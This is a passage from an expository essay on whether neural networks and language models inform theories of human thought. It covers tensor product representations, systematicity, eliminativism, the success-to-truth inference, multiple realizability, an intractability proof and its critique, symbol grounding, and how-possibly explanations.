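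With roles this simple, the left column of the grid holds the subject and the right column holds the object, like a pair of labelled boxes. Most earlier networks stored structured data in such boxes, which Smolensky thought unnatural for a network. His method goes beyond labelled boxes when the roles are distributed too. If subject is [2, 1] and object is [1, 1], "cats chase dogs" becomes [2, 1 / 4, 2] + [3, 3 / 1, 1] = [5, 4 / 5, 3]. Neither word's pattern appears in any row or column, and every unit helps to represent both words.

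We can still recover the words. To read out the subject, we need a list of numbers that gives 1 when multiplied with the subject pattern and 0 when multiplied with the object pattern. The list [1, −1] works, because 2 − 1 = 1 and 1 − 1 = 0. Applied to the rows of the grid, it gives 5 − 4 = 1 and 5 − 3 = 2, which is the pattern for cats. The list for the object is [−1, 2], which gives [3, 1]. Smolensky proved that such lists always exist if each role has only one filler and the role patterns are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others.

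A cruder method uses the role's own pattern instead of a specially computed list. In the example this gives [14, 13], five times the pattern for cats plus three times the pattern for dogs. The answer is mostly right, but some of the object is mixed in with the subject. This error grows as the role patterns become more alike, and disappears when they are at right angles.

The method needs more units as structures become more complex. Two role units can keep only two roles perfectly apart, so a third role needs another unit or it will blur into the others. Clauses inside clauses need products of three or more patterns. With 100 filler units and 10 role units, a simple structure takes 1,000 binding units, and one further level of nesting takes 10,000. But an overloaded network fails gradually. Smolensky, in *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*,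 says that such a representation "saturates gracefully". Unlike a memory with ten boxes, which has no room for an eleventh item, a tensor product network can keep adding bindings, though each one makes the rest a little harder to read.

None of this yet shows that the network is more than an implementation of a symbol system. Smolensky thought that a network built merely to implement one would be faster and survive more damage, but would be "just as brittle". He wanted networks to use the structure differently. A classical machine that turns "cats chase dogs" into "dogs chase cats" finds each word and moves it. A network can work on the whole grid at once. Replacing the first number in each row of [5, 4 / 5, 3] with three times the second number minus the first gives [7, 4 / 4, 3], exactly the grid for "dogs chase cats". The same arithmetic swaps any two nouns without the network reading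 out either of them.

A classicist can fairly reply that this is still the operation "swap subject and object", done in an unusual way. Smolensky's larger hope was for processing that no such rule describes exactly, in which many weak preferences act on the grid together. When someone hears "the bone ate the dog" in a noisy room, the word order is a reason to think the bone did the eating, but what the listener knows about bones is a reason to think it didn't. A system of weighted preferences settles on the interpretation that best satisfies them overall.

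### Whether the parts are really there

Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that tensor products do not have constituents in the classical sense. Anyone who writes "cats chase dogs" also writes "cats", and a classical machine likewise cannot store a complex expression without storing its parts. Tetzlaff (2006), in *Bee-ing There*, calls this kind of constituency concatenative. In the grid [5, 4 / 5, 3], by contrast, no unit or group of units has the pattern for cats. A theorist can describe the grid as a sum that includes that pattern, but only the activity of the units affects what the network does next. Similarly, a till that shows £7 may have added £3 and £4, but it would behave the same way afterwards if it had added £5 and £2. Fodor and McLaughlin concluded that parts which are not present cannot cause anything, and so cannot explain why thought respects structure. They also repeated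 the 1988 complaint that nothing about networks as such requires them to use tensor products.

In his eventual answer, Smolensky conceded that the activities of units cause the network's behaviour. But he held that the vectors encode trees of the kind classicists use, and that the structure of the trees explains why the behaviour is systematic without being one of its causes. Fodor (1997) rejected this too, in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*. Other connectionists had offered models by then, and *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) complains that it was generally unclear whether any of them met the challenge.

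Smolensky may have conceded more than he needed to. Once the role patterns are fixed, the grid can be split into a subject binding and an object binding in only one way, unlike the total on a till, which many sets of prices could produce. A unit with weights of 1 and −1 from the two cells of the top row responds to the first number in the subject's pattern, whatever the object is, so the subject has its own effect on later processing. Researchers can also change one part and observe the effect. McCoy and colleagues, who include Smolensky, edited a language model's representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" so that "clever" took the role of describing the object, and the model then behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". If something is a cause when changing it changes the outcome, these parts are causes, even though they share all their units with other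 parts.

The same finding can be used against Smolensky's original position. In 1990 he doubted that existing learning methods were powerful enough for networks to discover such representations, so he designed them himself. McCoy and colleagues now report that ordinary trained networks, including large language models, learn something close to tensor products on their own. They call this "emergent symbolic structure", and a classicist will say that it is what the dilemma predicted. The connectionist therefore has to show that the structure differs from a classical one in ways that matter.

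### Independence by degrees

Millière makes this case for today's networks by examining role-filler independence, one of the six marks that Quilty-Dunn and colleagues listed. Research on the inner workings of trained networks suggests that they learn a "fuzzy" form of variable binding. They store different kinds of information in different subspaces (sets of directions in the space of possible activity patterns), but these subspaces do not always behave like separate memory slots. Millière concludes that role-filler independence "comes in degrees".

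Suppose that reading out the subject of "cats chase dogs" gave [1.1, 1.9] instead of [1, 2], and reading out the subject of "cats chase mice" gave [0.9, 2.2]. Later steps would nearly always treat both as cats, even though the values varied slightly with the rest of the sentence. Such a network has real constituents, since the sentence has parts and the network uses them, but these constituents vary with context, unlike the symbols of classical theory.

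This strengthens Millière's objection that the language-of-thought hypothesis becomes trivial if reusable parts are enough to satisfy it. If the hypothesis instead requires something definite, such as discrete symbols fully independent of their roles, trained networks appear not to meet that requirement. In that case, they do not merely implement a language of thought, and the dilemma fails on the side classicists now rely on most.

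Digital computers are inexact too, yet nobody denies that they implement symbol systems. The voltage that stands for a 1 varies slightly, but a computer's circuits are designed to remove such variation at every step, so a slightly low 1 has the same effects as a perfect one. In a neural network, small differences can pass from layer to layer and affect the output. Whether a network counts as implementing a symbol system therefore depends on how much these differences matter to what it does. The classical description is accurate if they almost never matter, because the variation is then only a detail of the hardware, but it leaves out part of how the network thinks if they shape its answers.

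To draw conclusions about the mind, we also have to ask whether the elements of human thoughts stay the same when they are combined. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues believe they do, so they count the lack of full role-filler independence against tensor products. If human concepts instead change slightly depending on what they are combined with, that would support the connectionist view.

### Computing with and without regard to content

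A similar question of degree arises for inference. The philosopher Nicholas Shea, whose argument Millière reports, distinguishes computations that depend on specific contents from those that do not. Someone who has learned to expect thunder after lightning must still learn separately to expect smoke after fire, whereas someone who infers "A" from "A and B" uses the same procedure for every A and B. On the traditional view, neural networks can perform only content-specific computations. This assumption goes with treating them as heirs of associationism, the theory that learning consists of linking ideas through experience.

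Shea argues that deep networks also perform computations that ignore content. One of his examples is a type of program that learns from rewards and keeps a record of past situations. It compares each new situation with every stored one by the same measure of similarity, whatever they contain. Suppose two stored situations are relevant. One has a similarity of 0.9 and led to a reward of 10, and the other has a similarity of 0.1 and led to no reward. The program weights each reward by similarity and predicts a reward of 9. The procedure would be the same for a maze as for a card game. Language models have general procedures too, such as continuing a repeated sequence regardless of what it consists of.

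Classical systems keep the two sorts of computation apart because their rules are separate from their data. According to Millière, the design of a deep network imposes no such separation, and its computations can be more or less specific to their content. He connects this with a well-known weakness in human reasoning. "All flowers need water; roses need water; so roses are flowers" is a bad argument, but it is easy to accept because the conclusion is true. Hardly anyone accepts "all insects need oxygen; mice need oxygen; so mice are insects", which has the same form. Psychologists call this influence of content on reasoning a content effect. Language models show content effects too, and like people they tend to reason more accurately when a problem's content is familiar and plausible.

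The resemblance is suggestive, but it does not clearly favour connectionism. Classicists can reply that people have an ability to reason from form alone and that their beliefs interfere with its use. The models in Millière's comparison also date from 2023 or earlier, and systems that now write computer-checked proofs can evidently follow logical form when the task requires it, as can people with training. Connectionists regard attention to form alone as a skill learned through practice, whereas classicists take it to be built into thinking from the start.

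### Whether a network can have beliefs

If all the information in a network is stored across the same weights, perhaps nothing in it corresponds to a single belief. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that if human memory is a network of this sort, there are no beliefs, just as there is no phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. The view that there are no beliefs is called eliminativism. They took no stand on whether memory is such a network. They expected critics of connectionism to welcome the argument, since anyone sure that beliefs exist could use it to reject these networks as models of memory.

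They observed that in everyday psychology, beliefs are separate states with their own effects. Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. A butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs. Either belief could lead him to conclude that the butler is lying, and we assume there is a fact about which one did.

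Ramsey and colleagues then trained a network with sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit to classify sixteen sentences as true or false, including "dogs have fur" (true) and "fish have legs" (false). It learned them all and also gave the right answers for "cats have legs" and "cats have scales", which were not in its training set. But no single part of the network holds the information that dogs have fur. Each weight contributes to many judgements, so Ramsey and colleagues thought it made no sense to ask whether that piece of information had played a part in a given answer. A second network, trained on the same sentences plus "fish have eggs", ended up with different weights throughout. Both networks store the fact that dogs have fur, but they share no feature of their units or weights that one could identify with believing it.

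Ramsey and colleagues argued that the belief cannot be the pattern of activity that the sentence produces, because such patterns are fleeting, whereas people believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials, mostly without thinking about it. They also denied that the belief could be a lasting disposition to produce the pattern, because in their network that disposition is inseparable from all the others and cannot be active while they are idle. They admitted that finding a hidden, separate encoding of each proposition would seriously undermine their argument.

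Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, objects to a different step in the argument. Ramsey and colleagues infer that the representation of a proposition causes nothing because no separate part of the network represents that proposition. This does not follow, because a state spread widely across the network can still be a cause. Egan compares beliefs with the gene for sickle cell anaemia. Geneticists call the gene the cause of the disease although, she says, biochemists are unlikely to treat the structure behind it as a significant unit. The example is a poor one, since biochemists had identified the molecular change decades earlier, but the principle is sound. A rise in interest rates can lower house prices even though no physical theory would group together the events that make up either. Egan also cites a small distributed network whose designers could add or delete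 a single representation. In her view, ordinary talk of beliefs does not commit us to any account of how the brain or a network realises them.

Most connectionists stop short of eliminativism for reasons of this kind. Smolensky held that what a network processes often has useful symbolic descriptions, which deserve to be "taken seriously". Current language models also weaken the contrast the argument depends on. Ramsey and colleagues considered the objection that people can learn a single fact by being told it, while a network needs extensive retraining. A language model given the sentence "the keys are in the refrigerator" can use the fact at once, with no change to its weights, and an experimenter can delete the sentence to test whether a later answer depended on it. The information stored in the model's weights during training remains closer to the case Ramsey and colleagues described.

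### What connectionists predict and classicists do not

Classicists and connectionists agree that people often depart from the rules of logic and grammar. Classicists attribute these errors to limits on memory and attention, which are separate from the rules, so their theory of the rules does not predict what form the errors will take. Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, proposes instead that the mind, at the level of units, satisfies many "soft" numerical constraints at once, and that exact rules are a higher-level description of what it would ideally do. If so, the same process produces both the successes and the errors, and the form of the errors should reflect how that process works.

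One such mark is confusion between similar roles. If a network reads out fillers by the crude method, and the patterns for two roles are equally long and 60 degrees apart, the wrong filler comes through half as strongly as the right one. At 90 degrees it does not come through at all. Listeners should therefore mix up who did what more often when the roles are alike, even if the number of words to remember stays the same. "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved" may be so hard to understand partly because all three nouns are subjects of verbs still to come. Performance should also decline gradually as the load grows, with no fixed number of slots beyond which items are lost.

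The kinds of error people make could reveal which roles they use. Suppose someone sees the letter pairs *ab* and *cd* at once. If the mind binds each letter to a position, first or second, the combined pattern is identical to the one for *ad* and *cb*, so the person should sometimes report those pairs instead. If it binds each letter to its neighbour, as Rumelhart and McClelland's past-tense network did with sounds, the patterns differ and that error should be rare.

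A classicist can account for much of this by adding a memory in which similar items interfere, but the prediction then comes from the memory rather than the symbols. A gradual loss of systematicity itself is harder to account for. On the classical theory, someone who has learned an operation on variables can apply it to anything that fits the variable, however strange. On the connectionist theory, she should apply it less reliably as items become less like those she learned it with, even when they put no extra strain on her memory.

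## The view that engineering success says nothing about minds

Classicists and connectionists disagree about what the performance of neural networks shows, but both treat it as evidence about human thought. Sceptics think that is a mistake. In their view, a network that translates well or proves a theorem is a successful piece of engineering, and psychologists learn nothing about people from it. Some sceptics argue that a theory can be false even though a system built on it works. Others argue that a machine can do what people do by entirely different means, that no machine could learn to behave like a person in a feasible amount of time, or that a system trained on text has no connection to the things the text is about.

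### From success to truth

Researchers who compare networks with people often seem to assume that if a network's behaviour or internal activity correlates with people's, then the network does what people do. When they find such a correlation, they seem to conclude that their network does what people do. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, collected statements of this kind from neuroscience and rewrote them in formal logic, including a claim that networks provide "a suitable computational basis" for visual processing in the brain.

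The argument has a valid form: if P then Q; P; therefore Q. But Guest and Martin think that its first premise is false and that nobody really believes it. Anyone who did would also have to conclude from a network's failures that it was unlike people all along. For example, engineers can alter a photograph of a panda so slightly that people see no difference, and a network that usually classifies photographs as people do will label it a gibbon. Researchers who see this propose to train the network differently or to add something to it, and rarely conclude that it was never like people.

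Researchers do believe the converse, that if a network does what people do, its behaviour will correlate with theirs. But this premise and an observed correlation don't prove that the network does what people do. Similarly, rain makes the street wet, but a wet street doesn't prove that it has rained, because a street-cleaning lorry may have passed. Logicians call this mistake affirming the consequent, and van Rooij and Guest, in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), call this version of it the "success-to-truth inference". Guest and Martin also quote a 1988 warning by the psychologist Dominic Massaro that a single connectionist model can reproduce results that imply incompatible psychological processes. If a model would have fitted the data whatever they were, its fit is little evidence that it works as people do.

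The usual reply is that scientists hardly ever prove theories from data. They look for results that are more likely if a theory is true than if it is false, and such results can be strong evidence without being proof. Suppose a psychologist gives a 20 per cent chance to the theory that people perform some task the way a certain network does. She thinks that if the theory is true, the network has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at the task. How much its success should raise her confidence in the theory depends on how likely success was if the theory is false. If that likelihood was 80 per cent, her confidence should rise from 20 per cent to only 22. If it was 10 per cent, her confidence should rise to 69 per cent.

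Chess is a case of the first kind. In 1997 a computer that examined about 200 million positions a second beat the world champion, but hardly anyone inferred that grandmasters do the same, because no theory of human chess had implied that such a search would fail. Language and reasoning seemed different because Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument had led people to expect that networks without symbolic structure would fail there, so success was surprising on the classical view.

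But "the theory is false" covers several rival theories, and success does not count equally against all of them. The next example, again with invented numbers, divides the classical view in two:

| Hypothesis | Confidence before | Chance that the network succeeds | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People do the task as the network does | 20% | 90% | 31% |
| People use symbols, and nothing else could do the task | 40% | 10% | 7% |
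| People use symbols, but other systems could do the task | 40% | 90% | 62% |

Each figure in the last column is the product of the two before it (18, 4 or 36 per cent) divided by the sum of the three products, 58 per cent. The network's success almost eliminates the claim that only symbols could do the task. Most of the confidence lost by that claim goes to the more modest classical theory, which remains twice as likely as the network theory. To separate those two, the psychologist needs a result on which their predictions differ, such as the kinds of error people make.

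Guest and Martin say that probabilistic reasoning is "subject to the same constraints" as deductive reasoning. It is hard to see why, since the calculation uses only conditionals in the direction they approve of, from a theory to what we should observe if it is true. They also say in a note that they do not advocate applying rules of deduction to problems of induction. Their criticism does apply to anyone who reports a network's success without mentioning the rival theories, or who does not specify which property of the network is supposed to explain the mind. If the claim is only that the brain, like a deep network, transforms its inputs in a nonlinear way, it is true of everything the brain does and does not explain any of it.

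### The same result by other means

The modest classical theory survives in the table because of multiple realizability, the thesis that the same mental state or process can occur in physically different systems. Guest and Martin illustrate it with two clocks that look identical and keep the same time, although one runs on clockwork and the other on a microchip. Opening the digital clock would not show how the clockwork one works.

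Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij make the point more formally in *Modern Alchemy* (2025). They argue that "reverse engineering the mind", a phrase many cognitive scientists use to describe their work, covers two incompatible activities.

To reverse-engineer a substance, one must find a combination of ingredients and a method, from those available, whose product matches every relevant property of the target. European potters faced this problem with Chinese porcelain. They tried glass, soapstone and animal bones, and governments sent spies to China, before the alchemist Johann Böttger made true porcelain in Saxony in 1708. Because very few recipes work, each further property that matches, such as whiteness or translucency, is a reason to think that the potter has found the recipe, and a near miss may mean that only a small change is needed.

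To reverse-engineer a computer *t*, one has to build a computer *c* that runs every program *P* that *t* runs, and that gives the same output for every input *i*:

*c*(*P*, *i*) = *t*(*P*, *i*)

Two machines can meet this condition even if their parts differ. The Soviet Union and its allies cloned IBM's System/360 computers within a few years, and the clones ran IBM's software, but their internal designs could differ greatly from IBM's. One model, the ES-1040, combined several ways of fetching and queuing instructions in advance that no single IBM model had together. Infinitely many designs would meet the condition, and no general procedure can determine whether two computers meet it.

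Guest and colleagues accuse neuroscientists of switching between these activities. They say neuroscientists call the mind a computer, which implies that many different mechanisms could produce its behaviour, but then rate networks by how well their activity correlates with brain recordings, as if they were comparing samples of porcelain. Guest and colleagues consider correlations "utterly misleading" for computers. Two identical laptops have uncorrelated screens if one is playing a film and the other is being used for programming, while a laptop and a single-board computer can play the same film on very different hardware. Guest and colleagues add that neither kind of reverse engineering really suits the mind, because nobody designed it and there are no plans to recover.

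This is a good argument against inferring a shared mechanism from a high correlation alone, but a weaker argument that correlations are worthless. The two laptops are doing different things, whereas an experimenter gives the network and the person the same picture or sentence. Psychologists also want to know the algorithm, the middle of Marr's three levels, which both of the formal definitions leave out. Two calculators can give the same answer to every sum even if one adds digit by digit and the other looks up the answer in a table. A stopwatch can help to tell them apart, because digit-by-digit addition takes steadily longer as the numbers get longer. Psychologists use reaction times and errors in the same way. Multiple realizability makes it risky to infer the same method from the same results, but researchers can still gather evidence about the method.

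Fodor and Pylyshyn drew a stronger conclusion from multiple realizability. They thought that if networks merely implement the mind's symbols, psychologists have no more need to study them than a programmer has to study chips. McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, accept multiple realizability but reject this conclusion. The thesis supports the claim that a type of mental state, such as believing that it is raining, is not identical to any type of brain state, but it does not follow that psychologists can or should study the mind without studying what implements it.

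McGrath and Russin compare the psychologist with someone watching chess. People can play chess with carved pieces, on a screen, or with coconuts in the sand, so shape is not what makes a piece a pawn. A spectator who already knows the rules learns nothing about them from the shape of the pieces, but one who is trying to work out the rules can learn a good deal from noticing that all the pieces in the front row look alike, since this suggests that they move alike. Psychologists are in the second spectator's position because nobody gave them the rules of the mind.

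McGrath and Russin also argue that the phrase "mere implementation" is ambiguous and that "not all implementation is 'mere.'" In the strict sense, a theory specifies every step beforehand and an implementation has to match them all, so researchers learn nothing from it. But psychologists have never specified notions such as compositionality that fully. A network can implement compositionality in a looser sense, in a way that nobody had described, and researchers can then ask which operations it uses and whether it needed any of them built in.

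The chess comparison fits the brain better than it fits an artificial network. The spectator is looking at the pieces of the game whose rules she wants to know, but a psychologist who examines a language model may be looking at a different game. She still has to test on people any hypothesis about them that she finds there. Networks are worth studying as a source of such hypotheses, but the sceptics are right that examining the inside of a network cannot settle how people think.

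### The claim that human-like behaviour is too hard to learn

All of this assumes that a network could at least match human behaviour. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) reject that assumption in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They claimed to prove that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable", and concluded that any AI systems built in the near future are "at best decoys", which distort our picture of our own thinking. They object to treating the products of machine learning as minds or as models of minds, but not to describing the mind as a computation, and they want researchers to use the concepts and proofs of computer science to develop theories of cognition.

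The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to produce a human-like system from examples of human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation *s* with what a person did in it. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, quotes the formal version of her task, which has the name AI-by-Learning. She receives a number *K* and a way of drawing examples from a distribution *D*. She must find an algorithm *A*, with a description no longer than *K*, for which

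Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*)

Here *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, *B*ₛ is the set of behaviours that would be human-like in situation *s*, and *n* measures the size of the situations. The fraction is the chance that a behaviour picked at random would be human-like. If 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like, that chance is 1 per cent, and the algorithm has to beat it by the margin ε(*n*). The margin can shrink as situations get larger, but no faster than some fixed power of *n*. Dr Ingenia does not have to succeed every time, but her chance of finding such an algorithm must also stay above a limit of this kind.

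According to the Ingenia theorem, AI-by-Learning is intractable. Under standard but unproven assumptions in the theory of computation, the resources any general method needs grow faster than any fixed power of *n*. For example, if the work doubled with each extra detail in a situation, 100 details would take about 10³⁰ steps, or about 40 trillion years on a machine performing a billion steps a second. Van Rooij and Guest write that the sun will die out before anyone creates human-level AI by machine learning.

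The proof shows that anyone who could solve AI-by-Learning could also solve Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem that theorists already know to be intractable under those assumptions. The input to Perfect-vs-Chance is a set of strings of zeros and ones, each labelled 0 or 1, with a guarantee that either some short, efficient program predicts every label correctly or no short program does appreciably better than chance. The task is to determine which. Someone with a method for AI-by-Learning could treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, run the method, and check whether the resulting algorithm beats chance on new strings. If it does, the first case holds, and if it keeps failing, the second does.

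Guerzhoy objects that *D* changes its meaning during the proof. *D* is the distribution of human behaviour in human situations in the informal statement, but in the proof it can be any distribution from which a computer can efficiently draw samples. Human behaviour is not an arbitrary distribution. People's chess moves, for example, follow the rules of chess, and photographs of natural scenes have a layered structure. A method could work well on such data and fail on the strings in Perfect-vs-Chance. The proof establishes that no efficient method learns every function that an efficient program could compute, which theorists have known since the 1980s.

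He points out that replacing "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for ImageNet photographs" changes no step of the proof, which would then show that learning to classify those photographs is intractable. But networks have learned to do this since 2012. The proof would also rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones. Theorists know that a problem can be intractable in general while restricted versions of it are easy. For example, there is probably no efficient method for determining whether an arbitrary set of logical conditions can all be true together, but there is a fast one for sets in which each condition has at most two parts.

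One defence is that the proof covers only distributions that a computer can sample from efficiently. Guerzhoy answers that these still include data unrelated to people, such as labels produced by a cryptographic function designed to be impossible to reverse. Another possible repair is to note that people can carry out algorithms, including encryption, so some human behaviour really is that hard to predict. But people mostly need pen and paper for such algorithms, and if the data include their written steps, learning may become easy. If the data omit those steps and any secret key, failure to predict the result shows only that good encryption is hard to break.

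A sound proof would need a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, which nobody has. It would also have to account for inductive bias, which is whatever leads a learner to prefer some generalisations over others that fit the same data. Networks learned to classify photographs partly because their design suited the structure of images. Children also learn to behave like the people around them from only a sample of those people's behaviour, so a proof that ignored inductive bias would seem to show that children can't learn this either.

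Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, adds a reason to doubt the broader claim that creating human-level cognition by any means is intractable. If humans are physical systems and a physical process on Earth produced them, then either that process was tractable or something exponentially unlikely happened.

Van Rooij and Guest repeated the conclusion in 2026 without answering Guerzhoy, although their wording became more cautious. A preprint held that AI systems "cannot possibly approximate human cognition and behavior in any reliable way". In the published article, the systems "cannot realistically approximate" them in a way that is reliable across all domains. Van Rooij and Guest also grant that a system may predict or mimic people on well-defined tasks, but argue that tasks are not capacities. Reasoning, for instance, is the ability to handle an open-ended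 range of situations, and no laboratory test covers more than a few of them. This is a fair warning about how to interpret test results, and it does not depend on the theorem, unlike the description of all existing systems as decoys. Without a sound proof, researchers have to test a particular network to find out whether it resembles people in a particular capacity.

### Words without the world

Some sceptics hold that a system trained only on text cannot think about anything, whereas a person who thinks that dogs bark is thinking about dogs. They conclude that we can learn nothing about human thought from the system's fluency, however closely its output matches what people write.

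The argument is older than language models. Stevan Harnad, in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each entry explains unfamiliar characters with other unfamiliar characters, so the learner never reaches a meaning. Harnad thought a symbolic program is in the same situation, because its symbols mean something to the people who use it but nothing to the program itself. He proposed connecting the most basic symbols to perception, so that "horse" would depend on an ability to pick out horses by sight, and suggested neural networks as a way to learn that ability.

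Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar argument about language models in 2020. In their thought experiment, a highly intelligent octopus taps the undersea cable through which two stranded islanders exchange messages. It learns which replies tend to follow which messages, then cuts the cable and takes the place of one islander. It can manage small talk, but when the other islander reports that a bear is attacking and asks how to defend herself with some sticks, the octopus has no useful answer, because it has never connected the words with bears or sticks. Bender and Koller concluded that training on text alone cannot, even in principle, lead a system to learn meaning. Guerzhoy notes that such objections are hard to translate into the theory of computation, whereas many other arguments against language models amount to claims about what a system can learn from a feasible amount of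 data.

The thought experiment has held up poorly as a prediction about performance, since current models readily give practical advice about situations that their training data do not describe. But its argument about reference still needs an answer, because a system could give excellent advice about bears without any of its internal states being about bears.

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Millière offer an answer in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). They find that writers use "grounding" to mean five different things, including a connection to the senses, a connection between words, and agreement between speakers on what they are talking about. Harnad's problem concerns only reference, the relation by which a state is about something in the world. They explain reference using a family of philosophical theories in which a state represents something if it carries information about that thing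 and has the function of doing so. Functions come from a history of selection. For example, the heart's function is to pump blood rather than to make a thumping noise, because hearts persisted in evolution by pumping blood.

A language model's internal states can carry information about the world because the people who wrote its training text were in contact with the world. It is less clear that carrying this information is their function, since the first stage of training selects only for predicting text. Mollo and Millière give two reasons why it might be. First, developers usually train a model further on people's judgements of its answers, and if those people prefer true answers, this training preserves internal states partly because they correspond to the facts. Second, in limited domains, training to predict text may itself select for states that track what the text describes. On their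 account, a camera or a robot body is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. A system could have a camera but no states whose function is to represent what is in front of it.

The weak point of this argument is that the judges reward answers that seem true to them, so one could equally say that the function of the model's states is to please the judges. The two functions differ whenever a falsehood is convincing, because it pleases the judges but misrepresents the world. This objection has less force where success does not depend on anyone's opinion, as when developers train a model to write programs and test the programs by running them, though such training connects the model to programs rather than to bears.

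Even if language models refer to nothing, this matters less to the debate about the mind than sceptics suppose. The rules of a classical machine also operate only on the shape and position of symbols, which is why Harnad originally directed his argument at symbolic programs. If a lack of reference disqualified networks as models of how people combine and transform their thoughts, it would disqualify classical models too. A lack of reference does mean that no such model, symbolic or not, is a complete account of thinking.

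### How a network can refute a theory without resembling people

The sceptical arguments all concern the step from "this network can do it" to "people do it this way". Many theories of the mind, however, also include claims that something is impossible, such as reasoning without symbols or learning a grammar without innate knowledge of language. A single counterexample refutes such a claim, and it does not have to be a model of a person.

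Suzuki and Sugawara (2026) develop this idea in *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* with a distinction from the philosophy of science. A how-actually explanation identifies the mechanism that really produces something, while a how-possibly explanation shows only that something could come about in a certain way. For example, biologists once used a simple game between aggressive and peaceable animals to show that restraint in fighting can evolve even if selection acts only on individuals, not groups. The animals in the game all fight equally well and remember nothing, so the game does not describe any real species, but it can still show that restraint could evolve this way.

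The philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff calls a model "minimal" if no one claims that it resembles the world in any way. His example is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which one can run with two kinds of coin on a board. Each coin stays put if at least, say, a third of its neighbours are of its own kind, and otherwise moves to an empty square. When a coin leaves, its former neighbours of the same kind have fewer of their own kind around them, so some of them leave too. The board often ends up sharply divided, although every coin would have stayed in a mixed neighbourhood. Many people had believed that segregation on this scale requires strong prejudice or systematic discrimination. Schelling gave them a good reason to be less sure of that, although he did not show how any real city became segregated.

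Suzuki and Sugawara argue that language models can play the same part in linguistics, even if nothing inside them corresponds to anything in a human mind. If a model acquires a grammatical pattern without a constraint that linguists had thought necessary, that is a reason to doubt that the constraint is necessary. In their view, Noam Chomsky and others who dismiss language models as irrelevant to linguistics overlook this use because they accept only how-actually explanations. Those who want to replace linguistic theory with language models make the opposite mistake of treating a possible way to learn language as the way people learn it.

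Such a refutation works only if the scenario is credible, meaning that it is coherent and that people who know the field find it plausible. Unlike Schelling's coins, a trained network is a real system, so what it does is clearly possible for a machine of its kind. Credibility matters when the claim is about people. The claim "No network without built-in grammar can learn which verb agrees with which noun" is false if a single such network learns it, whatever its training. But "No child could learn this without built-in grammar" is about a learner with a child's memory and experience, so a network that has read far more than anyone could hear in a lifetime does little to refute it.

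Researchers also need a linking hypothesis, an assumption about which output of a model corresponds to which measurement of people. To test whether a model can distinguish the correct "the keys are here" from the incorrect "the keys is here", one researcher might compare the probabilities it gives to the two sentences, while another might ask it which is better. If the two methods disagree, it is unclear whether the model has the ability, and so whether there is a counterexample. Suzuki and Sugawara recommend testing several models with different designs and training data, because a result they all share is less likely to be an accident of one model's design or data.

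The counterexample must also lack what is necessary according to the theory. Researchers can easily show that a network lacks a rule that a programmer would have had to write in, but it is much harder to show that it lacks a structure it could have acquired in training. Classicists can always reply that a network that reasons well must have developed its own symbols. Until researchers show that it has none, its success refutes only the older claim that networks cannot learn to reason.

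## The view that symbols and networks describe the mind at different levels

In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths and colleagues propose that classicists and connectionists are each partly right. On their view, symbolic theories describe the mind at Marr's computational level, as a set of problems to solve, and networks describe it at his algorithmic level, as a procedure that approximately solves them.

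### The argument of 2025

The argument starts from three abilities that psychologists used to cite as evidence of mental symbols. One is compositionality. Language models combine ideas that are unlikely to have appeared together in their training data, as when one wrote a Shakespearean poem proving that there are infinitely many primes. Another is productivity. About 67 per cent of the sentences produced by GPT-2, an early language model, had a grammatical structure found nowhere in its training data.

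The third ability is quick learning, which depends on inductive bias. Suppose a learner is told that "1, 2 → 3" is a valid string and must suggest another. She might say "3, 4 → 5" because she is thinking of the number line, or "3, 4 → 3" because she expects valid strings to share characters with the example. Until recently, only symbolic models had biases like those of people. Networks can now acquire similar ones through meta-learning, which is training on many related tasks.

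Griffiths and colleagues don't claim that networks match people in all these abilities. A misspelling or a change of capitals can still alter a model's answer unexpectedly. But people also follow rules imperfectly, and by the standards psychologists apply to people, networks now do comparably well. If systems with no built-in symbols show these abilities, the abilities are no longer good evidence that people think in symbols. Griffiths and colleagues wrote before the AI proofs of 2026, which strengthen this part of the argument.

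The argument also draws on how the networks acquired their abilities. Networks trained from scratch on small, perfectly systematic data sets often failed to generalise systematically. The successful ones learned from natural language, computer code, mathematics and artificial languages, all of which Griffiths and colleagues count as symbolic systems. A good explanation of such a network's behaviour will therefore mention the system it has learned to approximate. The same could be true of people, who also grow up surrounded by symbolic systems.

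### Newtonian rules in a quantum mind

Smolensky proposed a different reconciliation in 1988, comparing symbolic theories to Newtonian mechanics and network theories to quantum mechanics. Newton's laws are not exactly true of anything, but quantum theory explains why they are very nearly true of large, slow objects.

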